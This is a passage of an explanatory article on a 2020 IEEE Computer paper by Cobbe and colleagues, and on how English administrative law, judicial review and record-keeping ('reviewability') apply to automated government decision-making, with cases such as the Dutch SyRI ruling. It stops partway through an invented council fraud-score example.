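# "Centering the Law in the Digital State": the 2020 case for building government algorithms around public law

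## Government automation and English administrative law before 2020

*Centering the Law in the Digital State*, an article by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee, Heleen Janssen and Jatinder Singh, appeared in October 2020 in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. It examines automated decision-making (ADM), which covers decisions about people made by software, or by officials relying wholly or partly on its output. Cobbe and colleagues argue that public bodies became interested in ADM because it promised efficiency and savings, and that the rule of law and the basic principles of good government are being lost in the process. All four have worked in the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group, which Singh, a computer scientist, leads at the University of Cambridge and now also at a research centre in Germany. Cobbe and Janssen hold doctorates in law,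 and Janssen spent fourteen years on policy and legislation at the Dutch interior ministry. Lee joined the group as a doctoral student in computer science.

Cobbe had laid the legal groundwork a year earlier in *Administrative law and the machines of government* (*Legal Studies*, 2019), which deals with English law and machine learning, meaning software that works out its own rules from past examples. Suppose a council wants to predict which housing benefit claims are fraudulent. Its developers choose what to predict and which facts about a claimant might be relevant. They collect old claims with known outcomes (the training data), and the software finds a statistical pattern linking the facts to the outcomes. When a new claim comes in, staff enter the claimant's details and the system returns an inference, such as a risk score of 82 out of 100. An official then investigates, refuses the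 claim or ignores the score. The council can act unlawfully at any of these steps.

### What judicial review tests

The rule of law is the principle that public power may be used only within limits set by law and enforced by independent courts. The Welsh Government (2021), in guidance for public authorities, connects it with preventing arbitrary action and protecting equality before the law and fundamental rights. Administrative law turns the principle into rules for public bodies. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a lay guide for civil servants, lists the main tests. An official must have a legal power and use it for a proper purpose, follow a fair procedure, reach a reasonable conclusion through sensible reasoning, and respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

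Judicial review is the procedure by which a court applies those tests. *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's introduction for the public, explains that a claimant can challenge the way a body reached its decision, but the court will not substitute its own decision. A judge who finds a legal fault usually quashes the decision and sends it back, and the body may then lawfully decide the same thing again. So a claimant whom the council's software wrongly marks as a likely fraudster has to find a fault in the process, and cannot simply ask a judge to find the claim honest.

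As a partial exception, a court can strike down a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. The Institute for Government calls this a very high bar and says that courts rarely grant judicial review on this ground. In one successful case, described in the Government Legal Department's guide, the Home Office refused a man's second visa application purely because it had refused the first, without looking at the considerable new evidence he had sent. The Court of Appeal held that this was irrational.

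Faults in a decision-making process are harder to find when nobody explains the decision, but English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Judges have created duties case by case. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set. In another case from the same period, the court held that a funding council did not have to explain the Institute of Dental Surgery's poor research rating, because the rating was a matter of academic judgment. Where a duty exists, the reasons must be intelligible and address the main points in dispute.

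Cobbe compares these cases with the technical literature on explaining "black box" models, and the two match poorly. A print-out of a model's internal weights would hardly count as intelligible. In another line of cases, judges treat after-the-event reasons with caution, and an explanation that engineers generate once a claim has begun would face the same caution. If a public body gives no reasons and the known facts all point to a different decision, a court may infer that the body had no good reasons. Cobbe extends that inference from human decisions to automated ones.

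### Authority to automate, and unlawful delegation

A public body needs a legal power for every decision it makes. A human official usually has to identify the statute that grants the power and act within its limits. A body that automates a decision must also establish that the law lets a machine make it. Parliament has sometimes granted both the power to decide and the power to automate. For example, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which Cobbe cites, allows a computer to make benefit decisions so long as an officer of the Secretary of State is responsible for its operation.

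Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applied in Britain in 2019, also restricted decisions made solely by a machine that had legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A public body could make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where they were necessary for a contract with that person, or where legislation authorised them. If it relied on legislation, the Data Protection Act 2018 required it to tell the person, who could ask it to reconsider the decision. A council that refused a benefit solely because of an algorithm's score, without any of these grounds, acted unlawfully even if the score was accurate.

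When Parliament gives a person or body a power, they may not delegate it unless the legislation allows. Ministers could not work under so strict a rule, so since the wartime *Carltona* case courts have treated the acts of a department's officials as the acts of the minister, who answers for them to Parliament. But in *Bourgass* (2015), which the Government Legal Department uses as an example, the Supreme Court held that senior prison staff could not authorise a prisoner's continued segregation on the Secretary of State's behalf, because prison governors hold an independent office and have a different relationship with the minister from that of departmental officials. Software holds no office or rank, and it is awkward to describe its output as the act of a minister.

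Cobbe's footnotes cite two cinema cases that are closer to the problem. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it show only films passed by the British Board of Film Censors. The court held the condition unlawful because the council had given its own power of judgment to the Board. Four years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, a similar condition survived because the council had kept the right to make exceptions. A council that refuses every claim with a risk score above 80 has given its judgment to the score, as the first council gave its judgment to the Board. If its officers can depart from the score, its position is more like that of the London council, at least on paper.

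### The official who defers to the software

Most public bodies keep a person in the process and put that person's name on the decision, but the person may decide only on paper. Under the Government Legal Department's guide, rubber-stamping someone else's recommendation is not enough, and the right authority has to apply its mind and make a conscious choice. EU guidance on Article 22, which Cobbe also cites under delegation, similarly counted human involvement in automated decisions only if the person had the authority and competence to change the result.

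Psychologists call the tendency to defer to automated systems "automation bias". Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the idea to studies of cockpit crews and use a 1996 definition, in which people treat automated cues as a shortcut that replaces careful searching and checking. The bias leads people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

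A 2012 review of 74 papers found that automation bias was fairly robust across research fields, but the evidence from public administration is weaker. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three experiments. The civil servants in the third experiment followed it less, which the researchers thought was because of recent news about a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits.

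In the second experiment, participants were significantly more likely to follow the lowest score when it belonged to a teacher with a Moroccan name. This selective deference is arguably worse than general deference, because the score appears to support the official's prejudice. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky similarly found that judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

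People also rely on software more when they trust it, when they have too much to do (or, in one study, too little) and when its output is hard to check. They may look more carefully when missing a problem would be serious. A court therefore has to find out how the official used the software in each case, and cannot assume that the official either accepted its output without question or scrutinised it.

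Kazim and Tomlinson identify several existing rules that could apply to an official who defers to a score, though as of 2023 no court had used them this way. An official who looks only at the score may have ignored relevant considerations. One who uses a score for a purpose it wasn't built for may have relied on an irrelevant consideration or made an error of fact. Following a score without reflection could amount to fettering, which means giving up a discretion by binding oneself in advance. An official who never examines the basis for the score may breach the duty of inquiry, which comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s and requires decision-makers to acquaint themselves properly with the relevant facts.

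They cite *Lavender* (1970) for fettering. In that case, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel because the agriculture minister objected. Cobbe cites the same case under delegation. Both labels fit, since a minister who always defers to a colleague has restricted his own discretion and let the colleague decide.

A breach of the rule against rubber-stamping is hard to prove. If a decision visibly leaves out something important, the claimant can challenge it on that ground without mentioning psychology. But a claimant who says that officials have come to obey a triage system needs figures on how often they depart from its prompts, and the rule is close to unenforceable without them. Kazim and Tomlinson think it can't be taken for granted that the government has collected those figures, recorded them in enough detail, or made them public.

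### Fixed policies, improper purposes and contractors

Even a diligent official can fetter their discretion by applying a policy too rigidly. Policies are lawful, and essential for consistency across thousands of cases, but the official must stay willing to make exceptions. In *Blundell* (2021), the High Court ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions because it deducted court fines from Universal Credit at the maximum rate without allowing for hardship. A score threshold can be just as rigid. Software takes in only the facts its designers provided for, so a claimant's unusual circumstances are missed unless an official reads the file. An unpublished threshold that decides most claims also looks much like a secret policy. Cobbe cites cases in which the courts insisted that public bodies publish their policies, including one in which the Home Office had been detaining foreign prisoners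 under a secret policy.

A public body must also use a power for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. The Government Legal Department gives the example of Blackpool council, which refused to consider a new lease for a solicitor because the firm had brought injury claims against the council. The court quashed the decision. The purpose can change when a council uses software. The council may build a score to decide which claims to check first and then start using it to refuse claims, or it may feed in personal data collected for an unrelated service. Cobbe pairs the public law rule with the GDPR's limit on reusing personal data for new purposes.

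Private firms build much of this software. In the *Servite Houses* case, a court held that a private provider of residential care was not subject to judicial review, even though a council had contracted the care out to it. Data protection law closes some of that gap, because the public body remains responsible for personal data that a contractor handles for it.

### Relevant factors and accurate facts

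The relevance rule requires a decision-maker to consider everything relevant to the decision and nothing irrelevant. A statute may require some factors and forbid others, either expressly or by implication. The decision-maker may choose whether to consider any other factors, as long as the choice is reasonable. In *Venables* (1997), which Cobbe cites, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had wrongly taken account of a public campaign when deciding how long two children convicted of murder should be detained.

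For a machine-learning system, the rule first applies when developers choose the factors. A model that omits a compulsory factor or includes a forbidden one will repeat that legal error in every decision that relies on it. A subtler problem arises during training, when the software keeps whatever predicts the outcome. A fact such as the hour at which someone submitted the form can predict fraud in the old files without having any bearing on whether a claimant is entitled to benefit. Courts also leave the weight of each relevant factor to the decision-maker, but here the software sets the weights, and the official may not know what they are.

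Ministers routinely rely on summaries, and in a 2004 case about a ban on a herbal substance, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister need not read every paper, provided the summary contains the material facts. The official could not defend the score as such a summary, because a bare 82 out of 100 contains none of those facts.

The Government Legal Department tells civil servants that the facts behind a decision must be correct and up to date. Since *E v Home Secretary* in 2004, a court can intervene over a mistake of fact, but only if the true fact is established and beyond serious argument, the mistake mattered to the reasoning, and the claimant was not to blame for it. This test is well suited to errors in input data. For example, if a council's system has someone else's income on a claimant's file, the claimant can prove the mistake with a payslip.

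Errors in the training data are harder to challenge. Cobbe cites research on mislabelled examples. If the council once recorded innocent overpayments as fraud, the software will have learnt to flag similar overpayments as fraud. Few claimants could discover such an error, let alone show that it changed their own result.

Inferences are the hardest case, since a prediction is not a fact that anyone can establish. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 9 per cent of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 891 people. Of the 981 people it flags, about 91 per cent are honest. Cobbe points to the statistical literature on this "false discovery" problem. An official who treats the flag as a finding of fraud has misread the evidence, and the duty of inquiry probably offers a better argument than mistake of fact. The GDPR helps a little,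 because it requires personal data to be accurate, adequate and relevant, and the body using the data must show that they are.

### Discrimination and the rule against bias

In *Gallaher* (2018) the Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a separate ground of judicial review, so a person scored differently from someone similar must show that the difference was irrational or broke some other rule. The Equality Act 2010 gives claimants stronger grounds. It forbids direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the body cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to consider equality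 when they act.

An official who marks down foreign names discriminates directly, and so does a body whose model uses race as a factor. A model may still discriminate after race is removed from its data, because postcode or family size can carry much of the same information, and the training data may reflect past officials' prejudices. The claim would then be for indirect discrimination, and the body would have to justify its model. Statistical accuracy may not be enough. In the *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, which Cobbe cites, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers price by sex when they had data to support it. A body that holds no data on ethnicity also cannot easily check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group.

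The legal rule against bias uses the word more narrowly than computer scientists do. A human decision-maker must not have, or appear to have, a personal stake or a closed mind. The courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. In *Davidson* (2004), a ruling was set aside because one of the judges had promoted the legislation at issue when he was a minister. A model has no personal stake in the result, so the rule applies most easily to the people involved with it. It would clearly apply to a supplier whose fee rises with every refusal.

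It is much less clear whether a skewed model could itself fail the observer test. Cobbe notes that a skew involving a protected characteristic may also amount to unlawful discrimination, and that is probably the safer claim to bring. The technical standard is also in dispute. She cites a study in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once except in special cases, so a judge asking whether a model was biased would first have to choose a definition.

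### What remained unsettled

Administrative law developed to hold human officials to account, as Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes in his work on how far judicial review suits automated decisions. In 2019, Cobbe wrote that there was "no clear understanding" of how English administrative law would apply to decisions made with machine learning. She offered her paper to judges and lawyers as a starting point, with questions to ask about a system and areas that needed more research. In 2025, Sales considered the fit still incomplete. Sinclair (2025) presented *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, a doctoral thesis on five doctrines including *Carltona* and fettering, as the first detailed and sustained treatment of how the grounds of judicial review apply.

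## The argument of the 2020 article

Cobbe wrote her 2019 paper for lawyers, but the 2020 article reached engineers, who choose a model's inputs and decide what it records. On her University of Cambridge publication list, the article is titled "Centring the Rule of Law in the Digital State", which is closer to the thesis than the printed title.

In their abstract, Cobbe and colleagues make one claim about the motive for automation and another about the legal problems it causes. Either could be true without the other, because a council's motive for buying a system, whether savings or good intentions, doesn't determine whether the system is lawful. The works they cite include a history of management reform, a government strategy, an audit, a study of an immigration scheme, a UN report and a test of a medical algorithm.

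### The efficiency motive

Christopher Hood's 1991 article *A Public Management for All Seasons?* is a standard account of New Public Management, the reform movement that brought business methods into government from the late 1970s. Reformers set measurable targets, made providers compete, split departments into separately managed units and tried to do more with less. Hood sorted the values people want from administration into three families: avoiding waste, being honest and fair, and staying resilient when things go wrong. He thought the reforms mostly served the first, and that nobody had yet shown whether the savings had weakened the other two. Cobbe and colleagues raise much the same worry about software.

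The UK Government Transformation Strategy of 2017, which the article also cites, extended the programme into the digital period with plans for shared platforms and better use of data across departments. The pursuit of efficiency and savings has outlasted several governments. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, quotes the prime minister, Keir Starmer, calling AI the "defining opportunity of our generation" and promising faster decisions and lower costs. In a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, few government bodies had deployed AI widely but 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. Sales thinks that efficiency and savings are still the main driver, and that they may override other considerations when budgets are tight.

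Efficiency is compatible with good administration. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, counts it among the values of administrative law, alongside transparency, accountability, rationality and participation. It probably matters to someone who has no income while an office works through a backlog. In an earlier article, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, Sales wrote that a government could in theory use its administrative savings to fund more generous benefits.

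Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who wrote the UN report that the 2020 article cites, doubted that governments would do so. He argued in 2019 that digital welfare programmes had very often come with smaller budgets, narrower eligibility and more intrusive conditions. If he is right, some of what governments call efficiency is a cut in benefits that gets less public debate than such cuts normally do.

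### Three systems that went wrong in different ways

In 2014, Ontario launched a new computer system for paying social assistance. The provincial auditor general's 2015 report found that it had miscalculated benefits by about C$140 million, including C$89 million in potential overpayments and C$51 million in potential underpayments. Workarounds left caseworkers with less time for claimants. The system was ordinary payment software with no machine learning, and the audit is better evidence of poor project management than of a problem peculiar to algorithms. But every underpayment also denied someone money they were legally entitled to, and that person had little chance of seeing where the calculation had gone wrong.

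After the Brexit vote, the Home Office used the EU Settlement Scheme to decide which EU citizens living in Britain could stay, and on what terms. Those with five years' continuous residence could get permanent "settled status", and most others got a temporary version. An applicant entered a National Insurance number, and software searched tax and benefit records for signs of residence. If the records covered five years, the applicant usually had nothing more to prove. Otherwise, they had to find documents or accept the temporary status. Joe Tomlinson, co-author of the later work on automation bias, called his 2019 study of the scheme *Quick and Uneasy Justice*. The automated check was convenient for people in steady employment. It was much less useful for people with few official records, such as someone who had spent years at home caring for a relative, and they might accept temporary status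 without realising that they qualified for settled status.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, had the strongest evidence of the three. They examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Using records from one large hospital, they compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their actual health. The hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care if their score was in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8 on average).

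The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. The American system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs quite accurately for both groups. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

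Obermeyer and colleagues studied American healthcare and did not test the algorithm against any rule of public law, but their finding is easy to restate in legal terms. An English public body that had a duty to allocate help by need, but allocated it by past spending, would have asked itself the wrong question. A lawyer could say so without settling what makes an algorithm fair. The error arose when somebody chose what the model should predict, long before any patient got a score.

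These works show that automation can deprive people of things they were entitled to or needed, and that those people have difficulty noticing. They do not show that government has become less lawful overall, because none of them compares software with the officials it replaced.

### SyRI and the Hague court

The Hague District Court dealt with a similar problem eight months before the article appeared, in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020). Its judgment ended *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), a legal instrument that let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Much of what is publicly known about how SyRI worked comes from that judgment.

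Dutch officials had been linking files for years. In 2005 they launched a project called Waterproof, which used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Presumably, high water use would draw attention to a person who claimed to live alone. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the pilots ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament then approved legislation without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their involvement. The legislation took effect in January 2014.

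A SyRI project started when two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, applied to the Minister of Social Affairs. They had to state their aim, the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, education, pensions, debts, fines and benefits. The Council of State's advisory division, which vets Dutch legislation, complained that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

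A government-designated agency replaced names and addresses with codes, ran the combined file against the model's risk indicators and restored the identities of the people it flagged. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then chose which flagged cases were worth investigating. The minister issued a risk report for each of these. The reports stayed on a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for them. A notice in the Government Gazette announced each project. Nobody had to tell the people whose data was used, or even those who became the subject of a report, though they could ask to see the register. The inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which it used on whole neighbourhoods, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem.

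Civil liberties groups, a council representing benefit claimants and two writers sued the state in 2018, and the country's main trade union federation joined them. The court accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that fraud was a serious problem, that there was a pressing social need to act and that the state should use new technology to do so. It rejected the claimants' argument that the law let officials collect data at random, because the law's list of data categories was long but closed.

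The claimants won on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. A state may interfere with that right only in accordance with the law and only if the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to its aim. The court found that the legislation failed the second test, so it did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to pass the first. It also left open whether SyRI made automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, but it found that a risk report had a significant effect on its subject's private life even if no investigation followed.

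The state's lawyers said that SyRI only compared existing records, using a simple decision tree, and did not predict anyone's behaviour. The judges could not check this because the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, fearing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court was willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it. It held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It declared that the main statutory provision on SyRI and the chapter of the decree that implemented it had no binding effect.

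Alston, who had submitted a brief against SyRI, applauded the ruling in a statement published in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). He said it was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a use of digital technology.

The SyRI case supports Cobbe and colleagues on the main point, because a government that wanted more efficient fraud control had built a system that a court could not properly examine. But SyRI already had a statute and a decree, conditions for every request, deadlines for destroying data and a requirement that each participating body consider proportionality. This legal framework still did not meet the standard set by the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch judges can set aside even an Act of Parliament that conflicts with the Convention. In a similar case, an English court could quash the regulations but could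 only declare the Act incompatible, leaving it in force until Parliament chose to change it.

### Whether automation can itself serve the rule of law

Software might also make government more lawful. Sales (2023) presented this case in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, a speech to information lawyers, before setting out the risks. One aim of the rule of law is to replace officials' whims with general rules, and a program applies its rules the same way every time. An immigration officer cannot check a decision against the hundreds of thousands colleagues have made, and may be acting on a prejudice without knowing it. Sales also cited research which found that a tool Durham police used to predict reoffending from 34 pieces of data was more accurate than experienced officers. Engineers can also program a system to log each step, which would help public bodies give reasons and courts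 review them. That would be valuable in England, where officials often have no duty to explain their decisions.

Coglianese goes further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, which is about American law. He suggests that responsible use of machine learning might improve on the status quo in both expert decision-making and democratic accountability, and that algorithms might follow the instructions of democratic institutions more faithfully than people do. He is right to ask about the status quo. Human officials lose files, contradict one another and treat people differently because of their names, and an argument against automation is incomplete if it ignores these failings.

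The best reply is that each of these advantages depends on how a public body builds and uses the system, and much of the support for this reply comes from Sales himself. Consistency is a benefit only if the rule being applied is sound. In *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), a taxpayer had reported a loss in a blank space on his tax return instead of in the expected box. The Revenue argued that the return contained a deliberate inaccuracy, partly because a computer would read each box separately. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a document written in English does not change its meaning when a computer reads it. A program that misread this return would also misread every other return completed in the same way. By 2025 Sales was pairing each benefit of automation with a risk, and his example for consistency was Robodebt, the Australian scheme that applied one wrong assumption about income to hundreds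 of thousands of people.

An audit trail helps only if someone can understand it and the government is willing to hand it over. The Dutch government knew its risk indicators but withheld them from the court. Accuracy is also a limited defence, because an algorithm can accurately predict the wrong thing, as the American health algorithm did.

Sweden offers a more encouraging example, which Sales takes from *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, by Zalnieriute and two co-authors. The Swedish student finance board fully automates some decisions, including some about loan repayments. The law still requires its officers to take responsibility for them, and an officer edits and signs the standard text before it goes out. People also control the appeals. Zalnieriute's article concludes that automation can both enhance the rule of law and detract from it. That seems right,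 so the 2020 abstract is too sweeping if it is read as a verdict on automation in general. It still holds as a criticism of governments that pursue the savings and leave the legal design until later.

### Binding law or guidance

Governments that accept the need for safeguards still have to choose between rules that courts will enforce and soft law, meaning guidance, codes and ethical principles that courts won't enforce. Britain has relied heavily on soft law. Its previous government published five principles for AI, including fairness and appropriate transparency, and told public bodies in guidelines to assess a system's likely effects before buying it.

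Sales (2025) distinguishes the values behind public law from the legal principles that courts have developed from them. Transparency, for example, is a value that an official can sincerely support while publishing nothing useful. The rule that the Home Office must publish its detention policy is a legal principle, which a detainee can rely on in court. Sales cites John Nay, who argues that words like "fairness" are too vague to guide AI developers until law gives them concrete content. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, draws a stricter conclusion from the same premise. Public law doctrine assumes that a responsible human being can give clear reasons for using a power, and he says lawyers should be sceptical of claims that statutory powers can be automated until algorithms meet the doctrine's standards.

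Daly argues for flexibility in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*. "Hard law is static law", he writes, and a poor fit for such fast-changing technology. Legislators cannot foresee everything, and a detailed code may tie officials to procedures that technology has made obsolete. In the Australian case of *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter from the tax office. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, so an official was free to make a less generous decision later. Statutes written with human officials in mind had produced a result that few taxpayers would think fair.

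Daly's main example of soft law is the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. As he described it in 2023, a department planning a system answered 48 questions about risk and 33 about how it would reduce that risk. The score put the system on one of four levels. At the lowest level, software could decide alone, and a general FAQ page was enough explanation. At the higher levels, a person had to make the final decision, and the department had to give anyone refused a benefit a meaningful explanation with the refusal. The government could revise these rules without going to Parliament.

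He did not think the directive was sufficient, however. It covered only new federal systems that served the public, did not address automation bias, and carried no sanctions. He also thought Robodebt might have escaped its stricter requirements, because a wrongly issued debt can be reversed and the questionnaire might not have rated the system as high-impact.

Daly's criticism about rigidity is fair when applied to detailed statutes. In the *Khan Properties* case (2017), which Sales describes, a British tax tribunal held that a computer could not issue a £100 penalty for a late return because the Act required an officer to do it. Parliament did not change the law until 2020, but in the meantime taxpayers had a rule they could enforce, and the government had to ask Parliament openly for the power it wanted.

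The charge is much weaker against general duties. The Hague court applied a right drafted in 1950 to a data-linking system of 2014 and didn't need to know exactly how the software worked. The duties to consider what is relevant and act fairly also apply whatever the technology. Human rights law may also reach further than ordinary judicial review. Daly notes that a Canadian court would rarely review a regulator's use of technology to decide whom to investigate, because no duty of fairness arises until the regulator takes concrete steps towards a sanction. SyRI was such a tool, and the Hague court treated the risk report itself as a serious matter.

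Soft law will settle the details that the general duties leave open, since no court will specify how often a council must retest its model. Raghavan (2024), in *The role of soft law in the digital state*, asks whether soft law supports or erodes public values in this role, and leaves the question open. She points out that governments tend to buy digital systems by contract, as they would office equipment, with little legislation or public debate. Manuals and circulars then become the main official account of how the system works. India's scheme for paying welfare directly into bank accounts, which she studies in her doctoral research, began with executive instructions and no overarching statute. Such documents may bind officials internally, but a claimant has little recourse in court when officials ignore them.

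English law narrows that gap somewhat, because a public body normally has to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. If a council publishes a promise to have a person check every fraud flag, a court may hold it to that promise. The council can avoid this risk by promising less or publishing nothing, which is a reason to put the most important safeguards in legislation.

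Raghavan's deeper concern is who writes the guidance. In the systems she studies, officials often revise it to match a technical update, so a change engineers made for convenience can alter the procedure citizens face. Courts often consult this guidance when they interpret the law. She wants closer study of whether the aims behind the technology are compatible with those of the public service.

Sales and Daly both look for an institution to do what judges and guidance cannot. Daly's paper suggests a specialised watchdog. In 2023, Sales suggested that Parliament might set up an expert commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists, which would see commercially sensitive code in confidence and could certify a system before a public body adopted it. He thought the commission might need its own legislation to work.

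## Designing automated decisions so that they can be reviewed, from 2021

A court, a watchdog or the expert commission that Sales suggested can examine a system only if somebody has kept the right records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who wrote the 2020 article with a fourth co-author, took up this practical problem in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Under the method they call reviewability, an organisation should design its whole automated decision process, including the work people do, to produce the records an overseer needs. The idea comes from judicial review. English judges cannot look inside an official's head, so they ask what the official knew and considered, and who really decided. An overseer can ask much the same about a decision that involves software.

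The method is meant for companies as well as public bodies. Cobbe and colleagues borrow administrative law's view of a decision as a process that starts before anyone decides and continues into the consequences, but they say they are not asking private firms to meet public-sector standards. For example, a bank could keep reviewable records of its lending, and a regulator would check them against financial services rules rather than the relevance rule.

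### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

Much of the research on accountable algorithms had tried to explain models, for example by showing which inputs raised a score. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations help engineers and answer some specific concerns, but they object that the fault often lies outside the model. A perfect explanation of a fraud score would not reveal that a council had bought the software for a different purpose. Explanations also require the person affected to understand the model before disputing its result, even though that person may have had no choice about dealing with it.

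They list six kinds of opacity. A supplier may conceal details for commercial reasons (intentional opacity). A reader may lack the technical knowledge to understand them (illiterate opacity), or the model's mathematics may not correspond to human reasoning at all (intrinsic opacity). Their own addition is unwitting opacity, where nobody records something because nobody realises it will matter. For example, a council might store every score for years but keep no note of the meeting that set the threshold.

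The other two kinds of opacity come from too much information, or information in the wrong form. An organisation can cause either problem on purpose (strategic opacity) or because it never thought about who would read its records (inadvertent opacity). A claimant's solicitor who receives four million lines of system logs may be no better off than one who receives nothing. Recording everything also takes a lot of storage and builds up personal data that could do harm if it leaked or the police took an interest in it.

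Cobbe and colleagues therefore set four tests for a record:

- It must be relevant to the people who will have to give an account and those who will receive it. A court and a software engineer need different things.
- It must be accurate, which includes being complete and representative.
- It must be proportionate, with no more detail than the oversight requires.
- It must be comprehensible to whoever has to use it.

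Some later evidence suggests that people need more than an explanation. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had finished. Claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This large gap is only weak evidence that access helped claimants succeed. Stewart, who did all the coding, thinks the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. He also counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure partly picks out people who already had a good case.

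### Four stages and twelve steps

The framework divides an automated decision into four stages, with twelve steps in total. The table gives examples of what an organisation might record at each.

| Stage | Step | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement | Tender, contract, checks on the supplier, rights to audit it |
| | Problem definition | The system's purpose and scope, minutes of the meetings that approved it |
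| | Impact assessment | Risks found, who assessed them, what changed as a result |
| Model building | Data collection | Where the data came from, whom it covers |
| | Pre-processing | Treatment of missing values, choice of inputs and proxies |
| | Training | Type of model, settings, versions tried and dropped |
| | Testing | Results for accuracy and fairness, and the definition of fairness used |
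| Decision-making | Deployment | Operating manuals, staff training, access controls |
| | Use | Inputs and output in each case, what the official saw and did |
| | Consequences | How the person heard, action taken, later quality checks |
| Investigation | Audit | Who checked the system and why, findings, repairs |
| | Disclosure | What the organisation released, to whom, when and on what basis |

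Earlier descriptions of the machine learning process focused mostly on the model. Cobbe and colleagues added commissioning and investigation, stages where managers make many of the choices that matter legally. At each step, the organisation works out who would have to answer for it (managers, developers or users) and to whom, and then decides which records to keep. Some steps will not apply to every system, and staff may move back and forth between them.

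Records of use have to show what happened, because daily practice comes to differ from the manual. This matters for the rule against rubber-stamping, since a manual that requires officers to read every file is poor evidence that they did.

Cobbe and colleagues pointed to existing kinds of record, such as datasheets, which describe a dataset's origins and limits, and model cards, which report a model's performance and purpose. They proposed no new tools and reported no trial. RAInS, a British research project that included Cobbe and Singh, lists a 2021 demonstration of software for managing such records in its *Publications*.

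### An invented example: the postcode in the fraud score

Suppose the invented council from earlier refuses housing benefit claims with a fraud score above 80 unless an officer steps in. Postcode is one of the inputs to the score. The council needs the address to know which home the claim is for, but in this town postcode is also closely correlated with ethnic background, which has nothing to do with whether a claim is honest. A woman with a score of 82 loses her benefit and applies for judicial review.

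The useful record from the commissioning stage is the impact assessment, in which an equality officer warned that postcode could stand in for ethnicity. The project board's minutes show that the board kept postcode anyway because the supplier's standard product included it. From these records, the judge knows that the council saw the problem and had no reason related to entitlement for keeping postcode.

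The model-building records show that the pattern partly reflected where the council used to look for fraud. Most of the proven frauds in the training data came from two estates where, according to a note on data collection, investigators had concentrated their visits. The developers' only stated reason for keeping postcode was that it improved accuracy on the old cases.

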